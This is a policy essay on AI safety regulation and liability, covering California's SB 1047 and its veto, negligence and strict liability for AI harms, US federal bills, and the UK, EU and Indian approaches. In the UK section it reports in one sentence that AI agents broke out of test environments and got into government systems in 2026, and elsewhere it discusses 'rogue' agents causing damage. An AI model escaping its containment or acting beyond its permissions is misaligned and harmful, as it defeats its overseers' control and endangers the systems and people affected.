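Schumer's argument depended on the committees, though. According to *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024), he hoped they would produce bipartisan legislation that Congress could pass before the end of 2024. The Future of Life Institute had warned in June that handing the work to committees risked delay, especially with an election coming. Republicans won the Senate that November, Schumer lost control of its schedule, and the year ended without a federal law requiring developers to test frontier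 models. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had applauded the roadmap, was still asking the Senate for enforceable safety standards.

Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said in May 2024 that the states were "starting to fill the void". California's legislature was already considering an AI bill, SB 1047.

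## California's SB 1047 and the dispute over liability

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, called SB 1047 a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The legislature passed his bill in August 2024, three months after the U.S. Senate's AI roadmap, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The dispute over who should pay when an AI system causes great damage has since moved to Congress.

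### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model, by training it further on new data, became responsible for the result if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency would update the computing thresholds every year from 2027, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

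Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of these:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
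- other harms of comparable gravity

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere didn't count, so a developer would not have been responsible for harm from a chatbot that repeated a chemistry textbook.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to promptly shut down training and every copy it controlled. It also had to publish a safety protocol with requirements specific enough for outsiders to tell whether it was following them. Wang and colleagues had trouble scoring the White House commitments because few were that specific. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.

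Most of these duties required reasonable care, so a developer did not have to remove all risk. In judging that care, a court would consider four factors, none decisive alone: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with protocols for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the dangers.

From 2026, each developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. A senior executive would sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

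The attorney general would enforce these requirements in court. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model that just met the $100 million threshold, that meant at most about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages, or an order requiring the developer to change its conduct, which could matter more to a large company than the fine. The bill gave victims no new right to sue but left their existing rights unchanged.

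### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to regulating models by size. He thought a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". He wrote that any solution had to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

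Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and thought a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. The same day, he announced that he had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A narrower successor, the disclosure law SB 53, followed in 2025.

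Newsom was right about the small models. The bill fixed the $100 million floor, so a cheaper but dangerous model would have been exempt even if the state had lowered the computing threshold. This is a reason to add rules for small models, but it does little to justify having none for large ones. His complaint about basic functions is weaker, because a developer can't know during training where people will use a general-purpose model, and the bill's duties concerned only critical harm. A hospital that used a covered model to write appointment letters would have had no new duties.

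The bill's supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes Wiener's case for acting early: "Let's not wait for something bad to happen." In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, said in the group's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the veto forfeited the country's "most promising opportunity" for guardrails.

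*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, staunchly opposed SB 1047. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), thanked Newsom for the veto. It called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" but said this bill would have stifled innovation and put California's position as the global centre of the industry at risk.

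If Wiener was right that the bill only codified existing promises, it should have added little to the companies' obligations. OpenAI opposed the bill, although it had agreed at Seoul that May not to deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its own threshold. While this looks bad for OpenAI, a company can sincerely mean to keep a promise and still worry about how a court would interpret it after a disaster. Under SB 1047, a judge rather than the company would have decided which risks were unreasonable.

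### What an injured person has to prove

The White House and Seoul commitments did not settle who compensates victims if a company breaks its commitments, or keeps them and still causes harm. Victims have to rely on tort law, the part of civil law that lets people sue those who injure them. The Trump administration accepts this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law works better than new rules would.

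Many critics of voluntary frameworks also want companies to be liable, but doubt that existing law is adequate. To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it fell short of that duty, that this caused her injury, and that she suffered a loss the law recognises. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and a patient dies because the staff can't read her records. Her family never dealt with the developer, so they would first have to persuade a court that it owed her a duty of care. Then they would have to show what a careful developer would have done, and that doing it would have prevented the attack.

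Causation is hard to prove because several parties shape what a model does. The developer trains it, another business connects it to tools and data, and a user gives it instructions. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few precedents on who pays for damage by a rogue agent. A developer could argue that its customer removed the safeguards, or that another company's model would have given an attacker the same help. SB 1047 would have made causation a little easier for victims to prove by requiring developers to take reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable to it.

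Criminal misuse by third parties further complicates liability. In a statement to Schumer's Senate working group, the Institute for Law & AI expected existing law to work well in some respects but to under-deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability* that, under nuclear law, operators remain liable for harm by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. They want AI companies to have similar responsibility.

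When an AI agent acts by itself, there may be no criminal either. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for software. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warns that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". SB 1047 had already covered part of this problem by defining one kind of critical harm as conduct that would be criminal if a person engaged in it. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three legal changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

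Courts would also need a standard of care. They can compare a doctor's or engineer's conduct with long-established practices, but frontier developers have had only a few years to establish any. Published commitments could help, but Wildeford explains that a precaution counts as industry best practice only once companies take it consistently, experts generally agree that it is sound, and it has become common, though not necessarily universal. He also summarises a paper by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think existing tort law could already apply if a company carelessly released a model that created a destructive computer worm, if a system pursued its goals in harmful ways, or if a developer neglected reasonable safeguards against misuse.

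A court can find a company negligent even if it took the same precautions as the rest of its industry. Otherwise, a whole industry could protect itself by being careless together. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which an American court found a tugboat's owner negligent because the boat lacked a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one. The court compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. A judge could similarly compare the cost of an AI precaution with the harm it would probably prevent, but the victim would need evidence of both, and much of that evidence is inside the company.

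Product liability is another route, since a victim can sue over a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide, the court let a product-liability claim proceed because it concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The ruling is encouraging for other plaintiffs, but it did not decide whether the company was liable.

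### An illustration: a disaster larger than the company

Even a victim who can prove their whole case may not collect damages. In a hypothetical case, a company worth $20 billion runs an AI system with a 1 percent chance each year of doing $200 billion of damage. A precaution that costs $0.5 billion a year would halve that chance. This would cut the public's expected loss from $2 billion a year to $1 billion, so the precaution is worth twice what it costs.

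Now suppose that the company is strictly liable and that courts never make a mistake. It can't lose more than the $20 billion it has, so its expected loss is $0.2 billion a year without the precaution and $0.1 billion with it. It would spend $0.5 billion to save $0.1 billion, so it doesn't take the precaution.

A negligence rule gives this company a slightly better incentive, although victims have more to prove. A company that takes the precaution has been reasonably careful and owes nothing even if the disaster happens, so it saves the whole $0.2 billion. But the company would still come out ahead, on average, by refusing the precaution, even if it predicted that a court following the tugboat case would rightly find it careless for refusing a precaution worth twice its price.

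| Rule | Company's expected yearly cost without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no insurance | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Negligence, no insurance | $0.2 billion | nothing | $0.2 billion |
| Strict liability, compulsory full insurance | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The costs in the table exclude the $0.5 billion cost of the precaution, so the company will take it only if it saves more than that. Compulsory insurance makes the saving large enough if the insurer can check that the precaution is in place and charges a premium equal to the expected damage. Partial cover could also work if it exceeds $80 billion, on top of the company's own $20 billion.

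The company wouldn't buy full coverage voluntarily, because even with the precaution in place it would pay $1 billion a year, mostly to protect third parties, when its own expected loss is a fraction of that.

Punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish, make no difference after the disaster, because the company has already lost everything. They could help if courts awarded them for smaller accidents with the same cause. Suppose the system also has a 10 percent chance each year of an accident that does $100 million of damage, and the precaution also halves that chance. To make the precaution worth buying under strict liability, a court would have to award about $8 billion for each smaller accident, or 80 times the damage. An appeals court might well reduce such an award.

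If victims always won under strict liability, a company worth more than $100 billion would have enough to lose that it would take the precaution. Google and Microsoft are worth far more than that. If victims win less than half the time, compensation alone will not make the precaution worth its cost for any company, however rich. Making cases easier to win therefore most affects the behaviour of the largest developers, and has much less effect on a small developer with a dangerous model.

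### Bills that would make it easier to sue

Most of the recent bills address the difficulty of proving a case. In September 2025, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in the US Senate. It would classify AI systems as products, and Hawley compared them to a defective toy car that injures a child (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025)). People could sue a developer for defective design, failure to warn of a danger, breach of an express warranty, or selling a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The last is strict liability, but the victim would still have to prove a defect, which may be hard when only the developer understands how the model was built.

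The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that businesses using a developer's model could be liable for misusing it or changing it without permission. These businesses could ask a court to drop them from the case if the developer was available and solvent. The solvency condition is useful because it gives victims someone else to sue when the developer can't pay, though few businesses could pay for a catastrophe either.

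The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* praised the bill soon after parents told the Senate about losing children to manipulation by chatbots. Drug & Device Law Blog (2025), which takes the defendants' side, objected that the bill's findings seemed to draw on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet decided liability. That is a fair criticism of the findings, but legislators don't usually have to wait for a verdict before changing the law.

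*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, covers much larger disasters. A developer would be strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did $1 billion of property damage, in one event or over any 12 months. Victims would not have to prove a defect. The bill would treat frontier AI like blasting or storing explosives, which remain dangerous even when people are careful. A developer could not argue in its defense that the model had "acted on its own".

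Only companies that train or control general-purpose models above 10²⁶ operations would be liable, and contracts requiring their customers to reimburse them would be void. That seems sensible, since a small business can't inspect or repair the model it rents. For less extreme harm, the Future of Life Institute wrote a companion bill, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), which treats the developer as the model's manufacturer unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. Developers, distributors and the businesses that deploy a model could share liability under this bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

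In October 2026, after a series of incidents involving AI agents, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts published a draft bill for discussion, the CLAIM Act, whose initials stand for "Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct". It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers and would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

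| | AI LEAD Act (2025) | Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill (July 2026) | CLAIM Act draft (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Developers, and sometimes the businesses that deploy their models | Frontier developers only | Developers |
| Harm covered | Harm to consumers and businesses | Catastrophic harm above set thresholds | Harm caused by AI agents |
| Is reasonable care a defence? | To negligence claims, but not to strict liability | No | No |

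Hawley had by then joined Democrat Chris Murphy in proposing another bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, so liability would still depend on whether the developer had been careless. The penalties could be criminal as well as civil, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

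Some drafts combine liability with preemption. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a March 2026 discussion draft that would have created negligence, strict-liability and warranty claims and overridden state AI regulations. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a later Senate draft that includes a duty of care. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that in November, after winning both chambers of Congress, Democrats were preparing further legislation on company liability.

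### Protection from lawsuits in return for good conduct

Other proposals offer developers a safe harbour, meaning protection from some lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed one in 2025 for developers that disclosed information about AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Her office argued that old liability rules exposed developers to "unbounded legal risk even when trained professionals are using these tools". NBC News reported that the protection would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct. The idea makes some sense when a doctor can check a tool's advice, but people harmed by a cyberattack or a pandemic have no such opportunity.

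Kierans and colleagues model their proposal on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for a radiological accident at the maximum insurance available to it. Victims can expect quick payment up to the cap, but the cap does not reduce the damage. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body could certify AI developers' safety practices, and that a cap on liability could persuade companies to seek certification voluntarily.

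Whether this is a good bargain depends on the company's wealth. If certification requires the $0.5 billion precaution, a $20 billion cap would give the $20 billion company no reason to apply. The cap would take nothing from victims, because the company could never have paid more than that, and even complete immunity would be worth only $0.2 billion a year to the company, less than half the price of the precaution. A company worth $200 billion would have much more reason to apply, but it already had good reason to take the precaution. The cap would also remove most of its financial interest in any safety measure that the certifier forgot to require. Unless the government makes certification compulsory, a safe harbour may therefore attract the companies that need it least.

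Dean Ball, a policy analyst, would keep lawsuits but limit regulation. His *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a draft statute that would require transparency about frontier systems, strengthen the common law (the rules judges develop case by case), and create a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary regulations. Disclosure would give victims some of the evidence they lack. But if policymakers relied on lawsuits during the learning period, they would learn about risks mainly after accidents, which is a poor way to learn about catastrophic risks.

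### Objections to heavier liability

Developers that publish their model weights have particular reason to worry. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't switch it off. SB 1047 required a shutdown ability only for copies under the developer's control, but the duty of reasonable care also covered copies outside it. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from any later version for five years after release. Because developers can easily foresee that somebody will remove the safeguards, few wealthy companies might dare to publish the weights of their largest models. That would hurt researchers and startups that rely on free models. But only the developer can decide not to publish, and without liability the victims bear the losses if it publishes. The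 U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would also require foreign providers to register an agent, which might help victims bring a case but would not ensure that a foreign company had money in the United States to pay them.

Cost is a weaker objection to SB 1047 than to a broad liability law. The bill's duties applied to developers of models that cost over $100 million to train, and an annual audit is probably cheap by comparison. Delay could cost these developers much more than an audit, especially if lawyers couldn't predict what a court would consider reasonable. The AI LEAD Act applies to a far wider range of software, so its costs would be a greater concern for small companies.

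Liability can also encourage secrecy. A developer that investigates and documents a danger may be creating evidence for a future plaintiff, so its lawyers may tell it to test less, keep fewer records and publish vaguer safety policies. Strict liability reduces this problem because whether the company has to compensate the victim no longer depends on what it knew, although its records could still help to prove causation. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep detailed test results and allowed courts to take a rigorous investigation into account. Kierans and colleagues think good documentation can protect companies too, citing research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records could significantly reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get.

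A related worry is whether courts are suited to handling AI liability. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) summarises a panel discussion held at RAND in October 2024. Participants liked the flexibility of judging each case on its facts, but they noted that judges often lack technical expertise, that state courts may rule differently, and that courts act only after harm has occurred. They were also sceptical that Congress could regulate quickly.

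The panel had more confidence in insurers, who can demand documentation, testing and monitoring before they sell a policy. This should work reasonably well for frequent, moderate losses. But insurers have no loss history they can use to price a catastrophe, and one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. The Future of Life Institute itself warns of harm on a scale that no "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb", and its summary of the strict-liability bill lists no insurance requirement. If the Institute is right about the scale, strict liability would help victims win their cases but would not ensure that anyone could pay them.

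A government can avoid this difficulty by requiring the precaution directly, since a rule that applies before the disaster doesn't depend on what the company can afford to pay afterwards. SB 1047 would have done some of this. The fine alone might not have been enough, because the $20 billion company saves a net $0.4 billion a year by skipping the precaution, and a first penalty would match that only if the computing power used in training had cost $4 billion. But the attorney general could also have asked a court to block the model's release until it was reasonably safe.

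## Critics of innovation-first policy in Britain, the European Union and India

Debates similar to the American one over voluntary commitments and legal duties have taken place abroad. Britain gave its existing regulators principles to follow, the European Union passed a binding law and then postponed parts of it, and India issued guidelines. Civil-society groups objected in all three places, though not always to the same thing.

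### Britain's principles without duties

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a policy statement that often comes before legislation). It asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields. *Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation*, a summary by IOSH, a professional body for workplace safety, lists them as safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and "contestability and redress", meaning that people can challenge a decision and have it put right.

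The British government planned no new AI law or regulator. Mishcon de Reya's *Government white paper proposes five principles for AI development and use* (2023) quotes its explanation that "rushed attempts to regulate AI too early would risk stifling innovation". According to another law firm, Wiggin, ministers might later legally require regulators to consider the white paper's principles, when Parliament had time. That duty would have applied to regulators, not to AI companies.

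A regulator can apply a principle only where it already has powers. *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, examined how far those powers reached, using independent legal analysis, two expert roundtables and a national survey. It assessed whether safeguards covered the whole economy, whether regulators could enforce them, and whether the government was acting urgently enough. It found "significant gaps" in coverage. UKTN's *UK AI regulation has 'significant gaps'* (2023) lists recruitment, policing and parts of the private sector among them.

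Britain has no regulator for recruitment as a whole, so a job applicant rejected by software would have to complain to the data protection or equality regulator and fit her complaint to that body's powers. The institute wanted an AI ombudsman to handle such complaints. Its legal analysis also found that the safeguards for AI-assisted decisions didn't properly protect people, and the institute asked ministers to rethink parts of a data protection bill then before Parliament. That bill lapsed at the 2024 election. Its successor, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, moved away from the institute's recommendations by giving organisations more freedom to make important decisions entirely by computer, although people can still contest them and ask for a human to intervene.

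In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, the UK government examined the case for new responsibilities for developers of highly capable general-purpose AI. It accepted that every country would eventually need legislation, once the risks were better understood, but did not say how well they would need to be understood.

### The letter before Bletchley

Two days before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, more than 100 organisations told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in a letter that the summit was "a missed opportunity". The campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. According to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023), the signatories thought the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI.

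UNI Global Union, an international union federation, quotes the letter's criticism of a "closed-door event" that was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier AI. Kate Bell of the TUC said AI was already deciding "how we're hired and who gets fired", but that working people had no place in the discussion.

The word "remote" is harder to defend since AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems in 2026. The complaint about who took part in the summit is stronger. Bell's example was a good one, because recruitment was one of the fields where the Ada Lovelace Institute had just found a gap. The declaration governments signed at the summit mentioned bias and privacy but gave rejected job applicants no remedy.

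### The frontier AI bill that Britain has not introduced

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's legislative plans, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. By December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill.

Ministers have sounded less and less likely to legislate. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying in September, "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". Within weeks the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he argued Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy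 and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

Narayan's argument is poor. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the position, since a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners but probably not a prosecution. Copyright law also does little to restrict training abroad. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over an image generator, it dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain. A dangerous model built in California could reach British users without anyone breaking the law Narayan was relying on.

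Britain instead has the AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical specialists who test advanced models by agreement with the developers. Narayan told Parliament in October (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess their own risks. He also said that ministers had spent the previous few weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to models before release. This work would have been unnecessary if the institute had a legal right to see the models. The ministers succeeded, and the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

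The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, made the same point in November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute but warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The MPs identified ten gaps in British policy. For example, nobody has a statutory power to inspect a model or halt its deployment, and developers have no general duty to report incidents. The MPs also found the routes to compensation inadequate and the protection for whistleblowers too weak. They recommended a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. These recommendations cover much of what both the Bletchley letter's signatories and the safety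 organisations want.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on 6 December. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it regulated, according to *UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). He also opposed a legal duty to test models independently before release, days after the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for such testing to become the norm. Officials reportedly feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the MPs' committee, replied that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

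Some evidence supports Reynolds's argument. In 2024 Meta withheld image-processing models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, and Britain is a much smaller market. But his argument also implies that the government has little leverage. A company that would withdraw its model from Britain to avoid compulsory testing could just as easily stop cooperating after a voluntary test that went badly. The institute could lose access in either case, but it would have a right to object only if the law required testing.

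Some rules may still come through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October. It would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours and would extend cyber rules to data centres and managed IT providers. Narayan said ministers were considering how the bill could also deal with loss-of-control risks and near misses. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would include independent checks on developers and quick reporting of incidents. An international agreement would answer Reynolds's objection that no country can act alone, if governments put it into law. For now, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent.

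### A voluntary code attached to European law

The EU's AI Act requires every developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe to document the model and have a policy on copyright, among other duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test for and reduce severe risks, protect the model and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025. The Act says little about how to carry them out, so outside experts drafted a code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission published it in July 2025.

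Companies can choose whether to sign the EU code of practice. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that doesn't follow the code must "demonstrate compliance through other means". A signatory can show that it follows the code's methods, while a developer that refuses to sign has to design its own and persuade officials that they satisfy the Act. The law firm Jones Day (2025) expected this to be more complicated and to attract closer scrutiny, though it noted that signing did not remove all regulatory risk. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

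About 26 companies signed the code at first, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, still including all five of those companies. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticized the rest of the code for "overreach", according to TechInformed. No Chinese company was on the original list.

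Meta refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created "legal uncertainties" and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, even though Meta had just refused. The complaint has a little truth in it, because Meta still has to meet the Act's duties without signing, and a company that dislikes both options has to choose the less burdensome one.

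The penalties are large enough to affect that choice. A developer that breaches the duties on general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Three percent of Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion is almost $5 billion.

The Commission could not issue fines under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, and it must wait until August 2027 for models that were on the market before the duties began. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes how the Commission's AI Office spent the first year mainly in technical discussions with companies. The Office expected those discussions to intensify after August 2026, with its formal powers held in reserve. Enforcement has started gently, and four months is too short a time to judge whether the Office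 will use those powers against a large developer.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that model developers had better access to the code's drafters than civil society did. Human-rights groups objected when a draft made it optional to assess risks such as discrimination. The final code served safety organisations better than civil-rights groups. It requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It asks them only to consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, when they look for further systemic risks.

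### The Digital Omnibus

Civil-rights groups had more to gain from the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and policing. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The amendments became law in 2026, and the table gives the resulting dates.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
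|---|---|---|
| Fines for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual content or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The new dates come from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

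The campaign against the package began before the Commission formally published it. In an open letter that November, 127 civil-society organisations and trade unions, including the network European Digital Rights, called it the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in the EU's history. They objected to planned changes to data protection as well as to the AI Act, and they considered "simplification" a euphemism for deregulation.

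The Commission replied that it was simplifying the rules without lowering protection. The technical standards for compliance were late, and without them a small business might have had to guess what the rules required, so a short delay was reasonable. But the delay leaves people like the rejected job applicant with less protection. For 16 more months, the company that sells the hiring software has no duty under the AI Act to manage the risk of bias or design the system so that a person can oversee it. She can still use data protection and discrimination law, much as she could in Britain.

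The campaign failed to stop the delay, though the new ban on sexual deepfakes adds a protection the original Act lacked. The timetable did not change for the rules on the most powerful models, so European civil-rights groups have much the same complaint as American groups had about the Senate's roadmap.

### India puts innovation above restraint

India published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. A committee appointed by the IT ministry wrote them around seven principles, or "sutras". Under one of these, "Innovation over Restraint", the committee preferred responsible innovation to caution, other things being equal. It saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage, because existing laws on information technology, data protection and consumer rights could deal with many of the risks. It recommended voluntary safeguards, a national database of AI incidents, and a new group of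 officials to coordinate policy. The guidelines also address harm, through sutras such as fairness and accountability, but they add no new rules that companies must follow.

The government's case depends on the quality of existing laws, which Indian digital-rights groups had criticised for years. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a campaign group in New Delhi, objected that the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets the central government exempt its own agencies on grounds such as security and public order. The foundation also tracks facial recognition projects run by Indian authorities. If an exempt police force misidentifies someone with such a system, the Act may not help that person, and the guidelines create no new right that would. The Act was also barely in operation when the guidelines came out. The government issued its detailed rules about a week later and gave companies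 18 months before most of their duties would apply.

India's IT ministry has said it would legislate if needed, and it acted quickly on deepfakes. In February 2026 it amended its binding rules for online platforms to require labels on AI-generated content and to give platforms three hours instead of 36 to remove unlawful material after an official order. The Internet Freedom Foundation opposed these changes too, warning that platforms would have no time for human review and would remove lawful speech automatically.

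That objection shows that critics of voluntary rules can also oppose some binding ones. The foundation wants enforceable limits on what companies and the state do with AI, but a three-hour deadline gives the state more power over what people may say. Some of the caution about AI laws in India therefore comes from distrust of the government that would write them, rather than from fear of stifling innovation.

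### What a law adds to a code

Much of the European code resembles the safety policies that developers had already written for themselves. A company can change its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause and explained why. A company that rejects or leaves the European code, however, must still comply with the Act, and officials can demand information from it and fine it. In Britain or India, a developer that ignores the government's principles faces action only if it has also broken another law.

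The arrangement keeps some of the speed and flexibility of soft law, since experts can revise the code without amending the Act and developers can use a better method if they have one. It also reduces the competitive disadvantage of being careful, because rivals that refuse to sign the code must meet the same legal duties.

Companies that dislike a code of this kind have more reason to lobby against the law behind it. The Omnibus showed that European legislators will postpone duties before they take effect, and a developer that could be fined billions of dollars would have good reason to ask for a similar delay.

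## State disclosure laws and the push for one federal standard, 2025 to June 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers tell the federal government about their largest training runs and the results of their red-teaming. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Over the next eighteen months, three states enacted safety laws for frontier developers, while Congress enacted none and the White House spent much of its time trying to override the states.

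### The AI Action Plan and its rival

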